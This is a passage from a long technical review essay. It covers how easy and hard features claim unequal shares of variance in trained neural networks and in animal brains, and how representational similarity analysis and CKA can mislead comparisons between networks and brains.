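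The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour features that depend on large areas of the input, which would also fit the results from the transformer encoders. However, MLPs with residual connections still favoured the easy feature. The preference for shape also depended on the images and the task. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and used only two-way classifications, ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. Switching to two-way classifications without adding objects only weakened the preference. In a related task, networks of both kinds also had to report whether two objects matched in some property. Simple properties explained more variance than these relations at the pooling layer, but almost all the differences had disappeared by the last hidden layer.

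The second exception involves dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Without dropout, every optimiser tested produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. With moderate dropout, MLPs trained with Adam, a common optimiser, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature, while those trained with plain gradient descent still favoured the easy one. The reversal appeared only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard one had reached 90–95%. Transformers trained with dropout on the letter task kept their usual ordering even above 99% accuracy.

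In their later article, Lampinen and colleagues state that the biases generally persist across optimisers and under dropout. This holds for the transformers, and for the MLPs before training has finished, but it understates the exception for fully trained MLPs. Other design choices mattered less. The gap was larger in deeper MLPs and somewhat larger with smaller initial weights, and width had little effect.

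Uneven variance therefore seems normal, but it is harder to predict which features will have more. Someone studying an unfamiliar network could not safely assume that the features with the least variance are the most complex.

### Evidence from larger networks

All of these are small networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones could behave differently. The nearest evidence from a more realistic setting is in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024). Fel, Béthune and colleagues studied a ResNet50, a 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet photographs, and decomposed the activity of its last hidden layer into 10,000 features. They scored a feature as simple if a linear decoder could recover it from early layers onwards, and as complex if the decoder could recover it only near the end. Grass, sky and watermark detectors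 were among the simplest, and whisker and insect-leg detectors were among the most complex.

Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it became decodable. By the end of training, they also tended to contribute less to the network's decisions than simple ones. Yet when Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features, performance dropped noticeably. They call these "support features", which matter little individually but a good deal together.

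These findings are compatible with the small experiments but don't replicate them. Fel and colleagues measured complexity, timing and contribution to decisions, but not shares of variance. Their measure of contribution multiplies a feature's size by its effect on the output, so a larger signal scores higher by construction. They extracted features with a method that aims to reconstruct the activity as closely as possible, so it may itself overlook weak signals. The work is also not fully independent, since Lampinen and Hermann are among the five authors.

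In the controlled experiments, the easy and hard features matter equally by design, but a network trained on photographs may rely mostly on simple features. If it does, its strongest signals may often be the ones that matter most, which gives some support to the assumption that a feature's variance reflects its importance. The removal experiment suggests that a researcher who studied only those signals would still miss something.

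Research from 2026 has mostly addressed the related question of which features networks learn first or rely on. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. For example, a language model's predictions early in training follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. The review cautions that networks may favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, because simple patterns may happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. The MLP experiments only partly rule this out. Both features equal 1 in half of the examples, but each value of the easy bit appears in half of the examples and each of the 16 patterns that determine the hard feature appears in only about one in 16.

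Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as data compression in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. A more complex feature takes more information to describe, so it is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more than that extra amount. They predict that networks will move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and they found this shift in the networks they tested on a partly artificial benchmark.

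Networks don't always favor the simpler feature, either. In a test by Shah and colleagues, each input combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half is enough to give the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photograph. But here too, the two features are alternative predictors of one label. No independent team seems to have measured variance shares in a large network while holding the features' roles equal, although Lampinen and colleagues have published a short notebook for repeating the basic MLP experiment.

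### Both features are in use

The researchers also tested whether the MLP uses the signals they had found. For each feature, they took the activity pattern that the regression predicts when the feature is present and subtracted the pattern it predicts when the feature is absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference in the last hidden layer and recorded the outputs.

Moving the activity along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about the easy feature for every test input and left every answer about the hard feature unchanged. Moving it along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, except that extremely large changes also affected answers about the easy feature. The network therefore uses both features, even though their variance differs tenfold.

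Flipping the hard feature required a much smaller change. The output has to put a large weight on a small signal, so a disturbance in that direction has more effect. Fel and colleagues similarly found that adding noise to the images changed the values of complex features in the ResNet50 more than those of simple ones.

The difference in variance also affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict a label from the activity of trained MLPs. The easy and hard features were equally likely to match the label. When both were only weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them equally, but as both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. When both features are highly reliable, a classifier needs only one, and it probably learns faster from the one with the larger signal, since a small signal requires large weights.

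Bakhtiari (2024) repeated a simplified version of this experiment for a blog post and got the same result. He then made both features unreliable and found that the classifier tended to answer as if the easy feature were absent. This matches his group's finding about human vision. In area MST of the monkey's visual cortex, more neurons prefer the expanding motion seen when moving forwards than contracting motion, yet people shown noisy versions of these motions tended to report contraction. In Bakhtiari's account, people judge the motion mostly by whether the neurons that prefer expansion are active, and noise makes these neurons look inactive. The simulation is informal, but it shows how the same imbalance could shape the errors of both networks and people.

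### Whether "bias" is the right word

One objection to the word "bias" rests on these consequences. If a weaker signal is easier to disrupt and later stages of learning use it less, then the difference in variance is a real property of the system, and a method that reports it is working correctly. The computations also differ, since a network can copy a single bit in one step but needs several to compute whether four bits contain an odd number of ones. Bakhtiari goes further and proposes that researchers count such imbalances when judging how closely a network resembles a brain, because they influence behaviour.

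Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with the objection. In the 2024 paper, they concede that one could reasonably describe a complex feature as playing a different "computational" role from a simple one, depending on where one draws the line between what a system computes and how. But they reply that the differences bias researchers' conclusions, whatever one calls them. Someone who looked only at the largest signals in the MLP would think the network reads out one bit, and would miss half of what it does.

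The reply is sound about inference, but the two causes should be judged differently. When a feature's variance is spread over intermediate steps, the network is not biased. Those steps are part of computing the feature, and a regression on the final answer does not count them, so the fault lies with the measurement. Learning order is a better example of bias, because it changes the features' shares of the variance without changing the function that the network ends up computing.

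## Whether brains also use signals that carry little variance

The network experiments matter for neuroscience only if animals also use signals that account for little of their neural activity, and if harder computations produce the smaller signals. Recordings from mice and monkeys provide reasonable evidence that animals use small signals, but almost none about whether harder computations produce them.

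### The task's share of cortical activity

In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a mouse's cortical activity relates to a task it has mastered. Each of their 11 mice grabbed two handles to start a trial, saw flashes or heard clicks on one side, and after a one-second delay licked a water spout on that side. The researchers imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and fitted an encoding model with a ridge penalty. Some predictors described the task, such as the stimulus and the mouse's choice. Others described instructed movements, which the task required, or uninstructed ones, such as whisking, nose twitches and other movements captured on video.

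The full model explained 41.2% of the variance. The researchers fitted each group of predictors alone, and measured how much less variance the full model explained when they scrambled that group.

| Predictors | Variance explained alone | Loss when scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

The two figures for the task differ because mice tend to fidget at regular points in a trial, so the movement predictors can explain most of what the task predictors explain. The task's true share lies between the two figures. Imaging of this kind pools many neurons, but the ranking was the same in over 13,000 single neurons from 10 mice, where the task alone explained 12.3% and uninstructed movements 32.6%. The ranking also held in a harder task that requires parietal and frontal cortex.

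These mice had to use information about the stimulus to lick the correct spout, but an analysis that ranked signals by variance would have put whisking and posture first. Licking did not stand out even in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal region that earlier experiments had shown to play a causal role in it, because almost every movement the researchers tracked made a large contribution there.

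The comparison with the artificial networks is imperfect, though, because nobody knows whether the mouse brain uses the movement signals. The mice were moving, and their brains may need those signals to control the movements or to interpret what they see and feel. Musall and colleagues did not silence any neurons, and they recommend inactivation experiments to establish whether an area is involved in a behaviour.

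The ranking also depends on how the researcher prepares the data. Many neuroscientists average activity over trials, which gives task signals far more weight because movements at irregular times cancel out. The task predictors reproduced this average almost perfectly. But averaging doesn't remove movements that recur at the same point in each trial. In the anterior lateral motor cortex, average activity rose smoothly through the second half of the trial, as it might if a decision were gradually forming. When the researchers divided the average among the predictors, the early part of the rise came from the task, the next part from uninstructed movements and the last part from licking.

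### What one visual area passes to the next

Another way to study which signals the brain uses is to test which part of one region's activity predicts activity in the next region. In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) recorded simultaneously from 88 to 159 neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, and 24 to 37 neurons in V2, one of its main targets, in anaesthetised macaques. They subtracted the average response to each stimulus, then used the remaining fluctuations in one group of V1 neurons to predict fluctuations in V2 and in a second group of V1 neurons.

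The prediction had the form

Y = XB, with rank(B) = m

where X is the activity of the first V1 group, Y is the activity of the neurons to predict, and B holds the weights. Limiting the rank of B to m forces the model to rely on only m patterns of V1 activity. The researchers looked for the smallest m that predicted about as well as an unrestricted model, and found that V2 needed fewer patterns than the second V1 group did.

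They then compared these predictive patterns with V1's dominant patterns, which they found with factor analysis, a method related to PCA that considers only the variation neurons share. Semedo's 2018 thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain*, where this work first appeared, reports that predicting V2 almost always required a larger number of dominant patterns than predictive ones. The two kinds of pattern predicted the second V1 group nearly equally well. When Semedo removed all the V1 activity that predicted V2, the remainder still predicted the second V1 group about 31% as well as before. V1 neurons therefore share large fluctuations that do little to predict V2 activity.

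This contradicts a simple assumption about variance only moderately, because the V1 patterns that predict V2 activity, though not the largest, need not be tiny. A researcher who kept a few more dominant patterns would recover them. In some cases, the dominant patterns were also the predictive ones. When the V2 neurons responded to a different part of the visual field from the V1 neurons, the interaction usually involved a single pattern, which was V1's most dominant one. When no stimulus was present, the predictive patterns again lined up well with the dominant ones.

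Activity in one area can also predict activity in another without being transmitted to it. A signal that reaches both areas from elsewhere, such as a change in arousal, would make their fluctuations correlate even if neither area sent signals to the other. *Dissecting the Contribution of Corticocortical Projections to Shared Cortical Variability*, a 2026 conference abstract, treats the source of these correlations as unresolved and describes experiments in mice that label the neurons projecting from one visual area to another.

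*Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns* reports that, in recordings made during a spatial memory task, activity patterns shared by the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex robustly predicted behaviour, while local activity in either region alone did not. A researcher who analysed one region at a time and sorted its activity by size could easily have missed the shared patterns.

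### Small and large signals in motor cortex

The motor cortex of monkeys reaching for moving targets shows almost exactly the pattern in the apple example, where a feature is easy to decode but explains little variance. *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* used 95 neurons from one monkey to decode which of five ways the target was moving. Accuracy peaked at over 70%, where chance was 20%. Decoding which of eight directions the monkey reached in was about 80% accurate. Yet the components for target velocity explained little variance, while those for reach direction were among those that explained the most. Decoding results were similar in two other monkeys.

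Some of the information about the target was in a third set of components, which captured how the response to each reach direction changed with the target's motion. These components were not negligible, so counting only the velocity components underestimates the signal.

Several groups have built methods to find neural activity that is relevant to behaviour, rather than activity with the most variance. Sani, Shanechi and colleagues (2021) model neural activity and behaviour together to find dynamics common to both. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that their algorithm greatly improved the decoding of behaviour in tests on four existing datasets. This improvement suggests that ranking dimensions by relevance to behaviour gives a different order from ranking them by variance, but it does not show that the relevant dimensions have especially little variance.

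*Revealing unexpected complex encoding but simple decoding mechanisms in motor cortex* claims that the brain often uses signals that carry little variance. The study used a neural network to separate movement-related signals from the rest, and found that 30 to 40 principal components carried useful information about movement. Earlier analyses typically kept between 6 and 15. The smaller components encoded movement nonlinearly, so a linear decoder could miss them. However, the eLife assessment published with the paper calls the evidence about encoding "incomplete", because the results may partly reflect the method. A flexible network trained to extract movement information might introduce structure that the neurons lack.

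But there is also good evidence that studying only the dominant patterns of activity in primary motor cortex can reveal something important about how it controls movement. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* compared these patterns across a range of wrist and grasping tasks. Individual neurons and muscles behaved differently in each task, but the dominant patterns were largely the same, and some of them mapped onto muscle activity in the same way across tasks.

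Which signals are large can depend on what the animal is doing. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025) reports that, as macaques tracked a target by varying a single force, groups of signals in primary motor cortex became active only when the monkey needed a particular form of control. A signal that is essential for a few seconds may therefore explain little variance over a whole session, and it would have no variance in an experiment that never required that form of control.

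### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Many neurons respond to several variables at once, as Musall and colleagues found for most of the cells they imaged. If the responses to each variable add together, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can separate the variables, as it did for colour and ripeness. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* gives an example from 1,150 units, mostly in primary motor cortex. Most muscles were active mainly when one particular arm moved, but neurons often responded to movements of either arm. The signals for the two arms still occupied separate dimensions of the population's activity.

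Nonlinear mixtures do something more useful. Suppose the monkey likes its red apples ripe and its green apples unripe. With the earlier notation, it should eat an apple when the product cr is +1. No weighted sum of neuron 1, which responds with 3c, and neuron 2, which responds with r, can produce this product. But suppose a third neuron fires more for ripe red apples than for the other three kinds:

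x₃ = 0.5(c + r + cr)

A readout can now double x₃ and subtract c and r, which leaves cr exactly. The product cr explains only 2.3% of the variance in the three neurons, but the monkey's choice depends entirely on it.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found such mixtures in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after eliminating individual neurons' selectivity for it. The mixtures also made the activity high-dimensional, meaning that linear readouts could divide the task's conditions in many different ways. This dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that correct performance relied on it. The study does not establish how much variance the mixed signals carried, but it gives a reason not to ignore signals that carry little.

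Common ways of sorting neurons can hide these signals. In the MLP, even the units most affected by the hard feature tended to carry stronger signals about the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a researcher who found similar neurons in a brain might group them with neurons that encode only the easy feature, or exclude them because they respond to more than one feature.

### What a voxel averages away

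A recording can lose a signal before any analysis begins. An fMRI voxel pools hundreds of thousands of cells, so the signal that survives depends on how neurons with different preferences are arranged. Suppose a voxel contains N neurons, each of which responds to a feature f with amplitude a, but some increase their firing when f is +1 and others decrease it. Treating the voxel as a plain average gives

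voxel = a f · (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the neuron's preference. If all the neurons agree, the voxel responds with the full amplitude a. If their preferences are random, the sum mostly cancels and the typical amplitude is a/√N. With 100,000 neurons, that is about 1/316 of the original amplitude, and the variance is smaller by a factor of 100,000. If the neurons form groups of 1,000 that share a preference, the amplitude falls only to a tenth.

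Averaging also shrinks the neurons' independent noise by a factor of √N, so averaging alone would not hide the feature. The feature is hard to detect because of noise that does not cancel, such as fluctuations in blood flow, head movement and scanner noise. A decoder that put a large weight on the signal would amplify that noise as well.

The best demonstration of this in a real brain is the failure, described earlier, to decode face identity from fMRI. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared scans with recordings from single neurons in the macaque face patches. The monkeys saw five men's faces from several viewpoints, according to Discover magazine. Both methods revealed viewpoint in every patch. Identity contrasted most sharply with viewpoint in AL, one of the anterior patches, where the neurons encoded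 both but only viewpoint could be decoded from the voxels.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to neurons with similar preferences for identity being only weakly clustered, so that their responses largely cancel within a voxel. The comparison within AL is persuasive because both features were measured in the same animals and region with the same scanning method. It also shows that the loss doesn't depend on how much the monkey needs a feature.

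fMRI can sometimes detect facial identity, even though it failed to in the macaque experiment. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that researchers could use activity in a face-selective region of the human brain to distinguish two famous people's faces. But familiar faces also differ in the memories and feelings they evoke, which may help a decoder, and the two experiments used different species and scanning methods. The success in humans therefore doesn't undermine the explanation for the macaque result.

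Even a plain average of neural activity is a simplified description of the fMRI signal, because some types of neuron may affect the signal more than others. In a 2026 study, *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, researchers recorded 157 neurons in the face patches of five macaques during scanning. Each animal's electrode tips occupied about the volume of one voxel. The researchers reported that the correlations fMRI measures between regions at rest reflect the activity of inhibitory interneurons, cells that suppress the firing of their neighbours.

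### Reasons to expect brains to differ

The artificial networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Brains may learn by different rules, and much of their wiring develops without training on the task. If an animal's brain acquired easy and hard features in another order, or through separate circuits, the easy ones might not carry more variance. Synapses also fail at random, so a brain might resemble the MLPs in which dropout reversed the gap, although dropout did not reverse it in the transformers.

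Energy limits are a second reason. Firing is costly, and a brain that spent heavily on signals it didn't need would be wasteful. A simple calculation shows what an economical brain would do. Suppose a feature has amplitude a and the noise has variance σ². The best linear readout then has an average squared error of σ²/(a² + σ²). If errors about the feature cost the animal w, and each unit of squared amplitude costs κ in energy, the total cost is

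w σ² / (a² + σ²) + κ a²

This is lowest when

a² + σ² = σ √(w/κ)

or when a = 0, if the right-hand side is below σ². With σ = 1, a feature for which w/κ is 4 gets a variance of 1, and one that matters four times as much gets a variance of 3. A feature that matters too little gets none. The difficulty of computing the feature doesn't appear in the formula, so in such a brain variance would be a fairly good guide to importance.

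Real brains probably depart from this ideal. The calculation covers a finished feature, but computing a hard feature also takes intermediate steps, which use energy and add variance. One region may also serve many downstream circuits that need different information. Either the mouse benefits from the large movement signals in its cortex, or energy limits constrain activity fairly loosely. Lampinen and colleagues report that the bias in networks generally persists under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. That penalty applies to connections and not to activity, so it is a poor test of what energy limits would do.

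The most serious objection to looking for small signals is that many of them will be noise. But a signal that is small in every neuron can still be reliable across a population. If 400 neurons each carry a feature with amplitude 0.1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the feature explains about 1% of each neuron's variance, yet a readout that averages the neurons would be right 98% of the time.

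However, neurons often fluctuate together, which limits how much noise averaging can remove. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, accuracy would drop to 62%. But if half the neurons preferred the opposite value of the feature, subtracting one half's activity from the other's would cancel the shared fluctuation and return accuracy to 98%. Large fluctuations therefore reduce accuracy most when they lie along the same direction as the signal. Small task signals in mouse cortex may remain readable despite the movement signals if the two lie along different directions.

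### Difficulty remains untested in these recordings

None of these experiments tests whether harder computations account for less of the variance in cortical activity. Musall and colleagues compared a task with movements, which differ in far more than difficulty. Target motion explained less variance than reach direction in the monkeys' motor cortex, but that region helps produce the reach, so the difference could reflect relevance to movement rather than difficulty. Recognising a face from any angle seems harder than judging its viewpoint, and neurons in the anterior face patches carried strong information about identity. That might count against a bias towards easier computations, but identity could be decoded successfully whether it accounted for a large or a small share of the variance.

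Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether natural systems share the bias. To test this directly, researchers could train an animal to report two independent features of the same stimuli, one easy and one hard, with equal rewards and the same movements for both. Once the animal was equally accurate on each, they could record single neurons near where the answers form and compare the features' shares of the variance. They could then silence the relevant activity to check that the animal uses it. They would also need to control the order of learning. Even then, an adult animal has years of visual experience that researchers cannot reset as they can with a network.

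## What representational similarity analysis can and cannot reveal

No unit in an artificial network corresponds naturally to a particular neuron in a monkey, and one person's voxels don't line up exactly with another's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed RSA in 2008 to compare such systems. Because it compares distances between stimuli, researchers can use it to relate fMRI signals to recordings from single cells, or the vectors in a computer model to the firing of neurons, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) explain in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

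In an influential early application, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how humans and macaques responded to the same 92 images in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. In both species, the response patterns for animate and inanimate things differed more than, for example, those for human bodies and human faces. The researchers chose a region in each brain to compare, but they did not have to match smaller parts of those regions.

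### What an RDM keeps and discards

In the apple example, a monkey whose two neurons mix colour and ripeness has the same RDM as one with a separate neuron for each, because the mixing only rotates and reflects the patterns, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Adding the same amount to every pattern also leaves the distances unchanged. No other information is lost, because if two systems have the same Euclidean distance for every pair of stimuli, one system's patterns can be rotated, reflected and shifted to match the other's. Correlating two RDMs also discards the overall scale, so if a monkey's firing rates were all twice as high, its RDM would still have a correlation of 1 with the original.

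An RDM therefore contains no information about which neurons encode which features. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen count this as an advantage. A downstream neuron that can take any weighted sum of the activity can compensate for a rotation by changing its weights, so how the features are divided among the cells doesn't affect what it can read out.

The dot products used in centred kernel alignment (CKA) have the same invariance to rotation. After subtracting the average pattern, a researcher can convert one table into the other with

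xᵢ · xⱼ = −½ (dᵢⱼ − d̄ᵢ − d̄ⱼ + d̄)

where dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between stimuli i and j, d̄ᵢ and d̄ⱼ are the averages of rows i and j of the RDM, and d̄ is the average of the whole table. Most of what follows about RSA therefore applies to CKA as well.

An RDM also preserves small signals. The squared distances in the apple example were 0, 4, 36 and 40, which equal 36 times the colour RDM plus 4 times the ripeness RDM. A researcher who suspected that ripeness mattered could recover both weights by fitting the neural RDM as a weighted sum of the two. Ripeness seems almost irrelevant only when the researcher reduces each model RDM's match to the neural RDM to a single correlation, which was 0.99 for colour and 0.11 for ripeness. With noisy data, the smaller weight would be harder to estimate.

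The table doesn't name the features, so the distances alone can't show whether the property separating two groups of apples is colour or, say, size. The researcher has to interpret the separation using knowledge of the stimuli.

### Comparing networks whose tasks are known

A correlation between RDMs gives so much weight to the largest signals that it could rank systems by something other than what they compute. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks whose computations they knew. They trained five networks on both an easy and a hard feature, five on only the easy feature and five on only the hard feature, then used RSA to compare them all. If the scores had reflected what the networks computed, those that computed both features would have resembled each of the other groups to some degree. Instead, they appeared very similar to the easy-only networks and very different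 from the hard-only ones.

This is mostly because the distances are squared. The easy feature has ten times the variance of the other feature, so it contributes about a hundred times as much variance to the squared distances.

The hard-only networks did not look particularly similar even to one another, although they had all learned the same task. In a second comparison, each network computed either several easy features or several hard ones. Networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues had found the same thing in 2024 among networks trained on pairs of features. Two networks that each computed two odd-or-even sums could look less similar to each other than to a network that only copied input bits.

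An imbalance of variance between two features can't explain this by itself, since these networks had no easy feature to compute. The different ways of building a nonlinear feature probably do. Take the two methods of computing XOR described earlier, and compare them with a third system that has one unit for each input bit and computes nothing more. The squared distances between the four possible inputs are:

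| Pair of inputs | XOR, method 1 | XOR, method 2 | Copies both bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The RDMs of the two XOR systems correlate at −1, while each correlates at 0 with the RDM of the system that copies the bits. By this measure, each XOR system is more similar to the copying system, from which a linear readout cannot obtain XOR, than to the other XOR system. Real networks mix many intermediate steps and would rarely produce such extreme values, but the ordering is the same as in the experiment.

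The 2024 results were similar with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two patterns and ignores their lengths. In the apple example, all four patterns have the same length, so the cosine distances are the squared distances divided by 20, and ripeness is as small a part of them as before. Spearman's rank correlation also made little difference to the 2024 results, although it raised the ripeness score from 0.11 to 0.45 in the noise-free example. In a trained network, activity unrelated to either feature also moves pairs up and down the ranking, which may hide the small, regular differences that a weak feature adds.

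These results come from five small networks for each combination of features, so they show that RSA can mislead but not how often it does. The scores described the geometry correctly, since the hard-only networks did arrange the inputs differently, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the networks computed different things.

### Different features with the same distances

A high score can also mislead, because two systems can respond to different properties of the stimuli and still have similar RDMs. Dujmović and colleagues call this a "mimic effect". They call it a "modulation effect" when the score for the same two systems changes with the choice of test stimuli.

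Their simplest demonstration uses two artificial systems, with points on a plane as stimuli. In one system, the similarity of two stimuli depends on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If one cluster of stimuli is around (1, 8) and another is around (8, 1), the clusters are 9.9 units and about 76° apart. Both systems separate them, so the systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly. If the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8) instead, they are still 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. The first system separates them and the second doesn't, so the correlation is low even though neither system has changed.

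The researchers then tried to produce a mimic effect with real neurons, using recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, fruits, cars and tables. They added a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image, in a position that depended only on the category. They placed the patches close together for categories with similar patterns in the monkeys' IT cortex, and far apart for categories with dissimilar patterns. They then trained a convolutional network from scratch to classify the patched images.

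The network learned to use only the patch, and its accuracy was around chance without it. Yet on patched images, its RDM matched the monkeys' RDM as closely as the RDM of a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images did. When the researchers placed the patches so that the distances between them were unrelated or negatively related to the monkeys' RDM, the match was significantly weaker. It was also weak when they tested the first network on images without patches.

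One could object that the experiment was set up to produce this result. The researchers needed the monkeys' RDM to position the patches, and the main comparison used an RDM averaged by category, which has only 28 distances to match for eight categories. The results were similar with all 3,200 images, but natural photographs do not contain patches positioned to match a monkey's RDM.

Dujmović and colleagues responded to this objection with another experiment, using the 92 images from the comparison of humans and macaques. This time they placed a single pixel in each image and chose its position using only the obvious hierarchy of the categories, not brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained to rely on this pixel matched human IT cortex as well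 as a network trained on natural images did. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

This is better evidence that the problem could arise in practice, because many properties follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a system that used only texture and one that used only shape might have similar RDMs. If the split between animate and inanimate things also accounts for much of the variation in the human RDM, almost any system that reproduces that split will score well, regardless of what else it does.

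None of these experiments establishes that such confounds explain any published match between a network and a brain. The researchers acknowledge this, but they think it likely. In a workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they point out that deep neural networks (DNNs) with high RSA scores fail to account for most findings from psychological experiments on vision. Confounds in the images would be one explanation for this contradiction.

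One could also reject the complaint by holding, as some philosophers and cognitive scientists do, that a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations. On that view, two systems with the same distances between their representations do represent the stimuli in the same way. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the distances still change depending on which test images are used. Defining representation this way also leaves open the practical question of whether the visual system recognises an object by its shape or by how its surface reflects light.

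They still accept RSA for comparing a brain with an RDM built from a stated hypothesis, such as luminance, because the researcher then knows which feature the distances stand for. The problem arises when the second RDM comes from another complex system, such as a deep network, whose features nobody knows. For those comparisons, they suggest testing on more varied sets of images and altering the images to separate features that normally occur together.

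### The same function with different distances

Two systems can also do the same job equally well but have different RDMs, even when neither has an easy feature that dominates a hard one. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four neurons that encode a direction.

Let the stimulus be a direction θ on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction θᵢ and responds with

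hᵢ = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ))

so it responds most strongly at its preferred direction and not at all to directions more than 90° away. The preferred directions are 90° apart, at φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. The angle φ sets the orientation of the whole arrangement. Changing it rotates all four tuning curves, which describe how each neuron's response depends on the stimulus.

The value of φ does not affect what a readout can recover. Subtracting the third neuron's response from the first gives cos(θ − φ), and subtracting the fourth from the second gives sin(θ − φ). These are the coordinates of the stimulus, rotated by φ, and a linear readout can undo the rotation with weights that depend on φ.

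The similarities do change, however. Suppose a researcher tests the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and φ is between 0° and 90°. The responses are:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | cos φ | 0 | 0 | sin φ |
| 90° | sin φ | cos φ | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | sin φ | cos φ | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | 0 | sin φ | cos φ |

Every pattern has a length of 1, because cos² φ + sin² φ = 1. Neighbouring stimuli share one active neuron, so their dot product is

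sin φ cos φ

and opposite stimuli share none, so theirs is 0. At φ = 0° each stimulus activates a single neuron, and all four patterns are at right angles to each other. At φ = 45° each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and the dot product for neighbours reaches 0.5, so their patterns are only 60° apart. No rotation of the patterns could have this effect, since rotation preserves angles. Rotating the tuning curves around the circle of stimuli is therefore different from rotating the patterns in the space of neural activity, and an RDM is invariant only to the second.

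The choice of stimuli determines whether the change affects an RSA score. With these four, the distances between neighbouring stimuli all change together, so any two arrangements with φ strictly between 0° and 90° have RDMs that correlate perfectly. At φ = 0° the six distances are all equal, so the correlation is undefined. Adding the four directions halfway between makes eight evenly spaced stimuli. With squared distances, the RDMs for φ = 0° and φ = 45° then correlate at 0.66, even though the two arrangements encode direction equally well. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect.

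The two arrangements are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry of the circle. All directions must be equally common, and an error must be equally serious wherever it occurs. Turning the stimulus must either turn the correct answer by the same angle, as when an animal points towards something, or leave the answer unchanged, as when it names an object regardless of orientation. The proof covers every task that meets these conditions, and it also holds for noisy neurons if the noise depends on the stimulus only through the neuron's noise-free response, as in the usual models of random firing. But if an animal had to treat vertical and horizontal lines differently from tilted ones, φ could affect its performance and the equivalence would fail.

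The effect also shrinks as neurons are added. If the width of the tuning curves stays the same and the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity varies over a range of

(2/n) tan(π/n)

which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for 16. A brain region with thousands of broadly tuned neurons would show almost none of it for a single circular variable. However, narrower tuning brings the effect back, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth expect the number of neurons needed to suppress it to rise exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the stimuli vary. Training can reduce the effective number of neurons as well. When they added a penalty on activity to imitate the cost of firing, all but four of a network's 15 neurons fell silent.

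They also looked for the effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, and estimated φ for each network from its tuning curves. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between the representations of two test images was strongly correlated with the absolute value of φ (0.76), while the error in the reproduced images was almost uncorrelated with it (0.03). The CKA score between two networks fell as the difference between their φ values grew, with a correlation of −0.91.

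That is solid evidence for this kind of network, but the paper is more cautious about larger ones. In three standard image models, RDMs for rotated images also changed with the starting angle. These models had learned to recognise objects in photographs, where objects are more often upright than upside down, so the angles may not be equivalent for them. The paper presents the result from these models only as proof that the effect can occur.

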